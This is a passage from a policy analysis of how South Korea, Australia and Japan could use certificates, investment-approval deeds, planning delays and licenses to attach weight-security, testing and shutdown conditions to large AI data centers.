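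The South Korean government has to move 693 systems out of its Daejeon center. If hosting each one cost 1 billion won a year, which seems high for the many small ones, the total would be about US$460 million, a sixth of the AI data center's annual cost of US$2.8 billion. But several companies would share that money, and most of it would pay for ordinary servers and storage. A developer that won a tenth of it would receive US$46 million a year, less than 2% of the AI data center's annual cost.

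So neither government's decision to grant or refuse a certificate would determine whether such a site succeeds. But a developer would weigh the profit from a contract against the cost of meeting its condition. At an assumed profit margin of 30%, a A$283 million contract earns about A$85 million. A sensible developer would therefore agree to share existing test reports and give an institute a few weeks' access to a model, which might cost a few million dollars. It would give up the contract if it had to rebuild every hall to withstand attacks by the most capable states, since that could cost hundreds of millions.

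If the condition applied only to hosting, the developer might still keep the government's business by licensing its model to Amazon's certified cloud. It would lose that business only if the condition applied to the model on every cloud that offers it.

Cloud providers have more to lose than developers, because they sell to far more public bodies and may have to pay moving costs after a breach. A certificate can also affect private sales when other buyers copy the government's requirements, as American software companies say has happened in Korean health care. A developer that expected Australian banks to ask for the same certificate would value it at much more than its sales to ministries.

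Delaying a data center's opening gives the state much more leverage. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a data center a year sooner is worth more than US$500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. If we use the A$11.1 billion building price as the site's value, a year's delay costs at least A$555 million, or A$46 million a month. Less than two months of delay would cost as much as the profit on the whole Amazon contract.

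Queensland's pause on Western Downs lasts 60 business days, or at least 12 weeks. By the same arithmetic, the pause costs about A$90 million if it delays only the first building and about A$370 million if it delays the whole campus. These costs are roughly estimated, and the pause may cost nothing if the builders were going to be late anyway. Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026) reports that the companies publicly supported the state's timetable, and the potential costs help explain why they didn't fight it.

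The state can't simply use that delay to obtain a safety condition. The deputy premier, Jarrod Bleijie, who may take over the assessment, wants new data centers to help lower energy prices and protect water and "data sovereignty", but these goals are quite different from testing models. Planning officials who held up a site over biological risks would be using a power parliament gave them for other reasons, and the developer could challenge them in court.

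### Certification terms inside an investment approval

An Australian investment approval can cover a developer with no local customers, because a long lease of land may need the Treasurer's consent. The HCF can't do that, but the government has spent five years working out how to write and supervise its terms. The Treasurer could put the two together by approving the lease on condition that the developer signs a deed modeled on the HCF's. For the 500 MW site, the deed might require the developer to:

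- report a planned change in its ownership or control, or a plan to let another developer use the machines, and wait for an answer;
- protect its model weights to a stated security level, with inspections;
- let the AI Safety Institute test new frontier models before they run at the site;
- accept penalties that rise with the seriousness of a breach.

Requiring providers to wait for an answer would improve on the HCF, whose public rules require only a report. The penalties would have to replace the HCF's moving-cost clause, which is useless when the government has nothing to move.

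This design needs no new statute if the Treasurer can show that the terms serve the national interest. Its main weakness is that a deed signed in 2027 for a 20-year lease will describe safety tests that may be outdated by 2030. The Treasurer could refer instead to a published standard that the government updates, though no developer would agree to follow unlimited future rules. A cap on the cost of new requirements, or a right to end the lease, would make such a standard easier to accept.

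Australia has proposed adding something similar to its critical infrastructure law. Gilbert + Tobin's *Strengthening critical infrastructure resilience* describes a new power for the minister to impose ownership-related conditions, such as access controls, staff vetting and audits. These resemble the HCF's terms, but the minister could impose them without the company's signature. The government also proposed that the minister get tailored advice from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, before giving a direction, instead of the formal adverse assessment that the law now requires. Mallesons' *Proposal to significantly extend and enhance the enforcement of the SOCI Act* notes that the amendments to the minister's powers were still to come. The amendments would help with the 500 MW site only if the minister first brought it under the Act.

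Another proposed change, according to Lander & Rogers, would allow certification schemes for companies that supply critical infrastructure operators, to help the operators check those suppliers' cyber security. If banks and power companies asked AI suppliers for a certificate on the security of model weights, a developer that declined certification would lose far more business than its government contracts. The proposal is about cyber security, so tests for other dangerous abilities would again need a separate basis.

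South Korea could help developers open AI data centers sooner if they accept certain conditions. In May its parliament passed a special act to promote AI data centers, which takes effect in February 2027 and is meant to address power shortages and complicated licensing, according to Shin & Kim. Carnegie's estimate implies that a developer that opened a year sooner because of the act would gain more than 5% of the site's value. In return, the ministry could ask the developer to protect model weights and have a tested shutdown procedure, whether or not the site had any public customers. Parliament might have to amend the act first, since the six bills it combined, which came from both sides of the chamber, all aimed to remove obstacles.

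Japan could do something similar through its plan to give some data centers earlier grid connections. It could ask applicants to fill in ESPA's supplier form, plus a question about their ultimate parent, and to accept a security standard for model weights. This would be quicker than adding a sector to ESPA, but developers that could wait for power or supply their own could avoid these conditions.

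### The case for a license

A license for large AI data centers would cover all three versions of the 500 MW site, because the company would need it to operate. The state could also change its conditions as AI models changed, without waiting for a new lease or purchase.

Singapore is planning two licenses of this general kind, one for major digital infrastructure, including clouds, and one for data-center operators, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MDDI and IMDA consult on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). The bill is about security, resilience and environmental sustainability, so it is not a precedent for testing models. But Singapore is prepared to license data-center operators even though it wants data centers.

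A short license could avoid duplicating AI law by covering what the landlord knows best. Opponents could object that South Korea already has duties for frontier developers and that Australia plans a regulator for them. A second set of model tests would be pointless, because the landlord couldn't carry them out. The license would instead require the landlord to register its tenants, keep power readings, maintain a shutdown procedure, and rent large amounts of capacity only to developers registered with the AI regulator. A developer that ignored the regulator would then have trouble finding a data center to rent in the country.

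The landlord's compliance costs would be small. A$10 million a year, probably more than such a license needs, is 0.25% of the site's annual cost. A review that delayed the opening would cost much more, at A$46 million for one month or A$185 million for four. The law should therefore set a deadline for the review and let it run during construction, which takes long enough for several reviews.

A harder objection is that these countries need the developers more than the developers need them. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers can't build frontier AI and should focus on getting access to it, since a country with weaker AI than its adversaries have is less secure. A host that demanded too much might lose both the data center and access to the best models to a neighbor that demanded less.

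*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that such countries should keep as much economic and military leverage as they can and be willing to turn to China if the United States denies them adequate access. Carrying out that threat would be very damaging for three American allies, and the US government knows it. They could more believably threaten to withhold the power and permits that developers are short of. This threat would be stronger if the three agreed on similar conditions, because a developer turned away from Osaka could not then get easier terms in Ulsan or Queensland, though it could still build in Texas.

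The American government may also want a say in conditions at such sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* asks which AI assets and workloads should go to which countries, and on what terms, before investments "harden into dependencies". It cites the drone strikes of 1 March, which damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Washington and the host government would both want the model weights well guarded, but they could easily disagree about whether the host's inspectors may test the model. The developer would need to know whose rules applied before it installed 357,000 chips.
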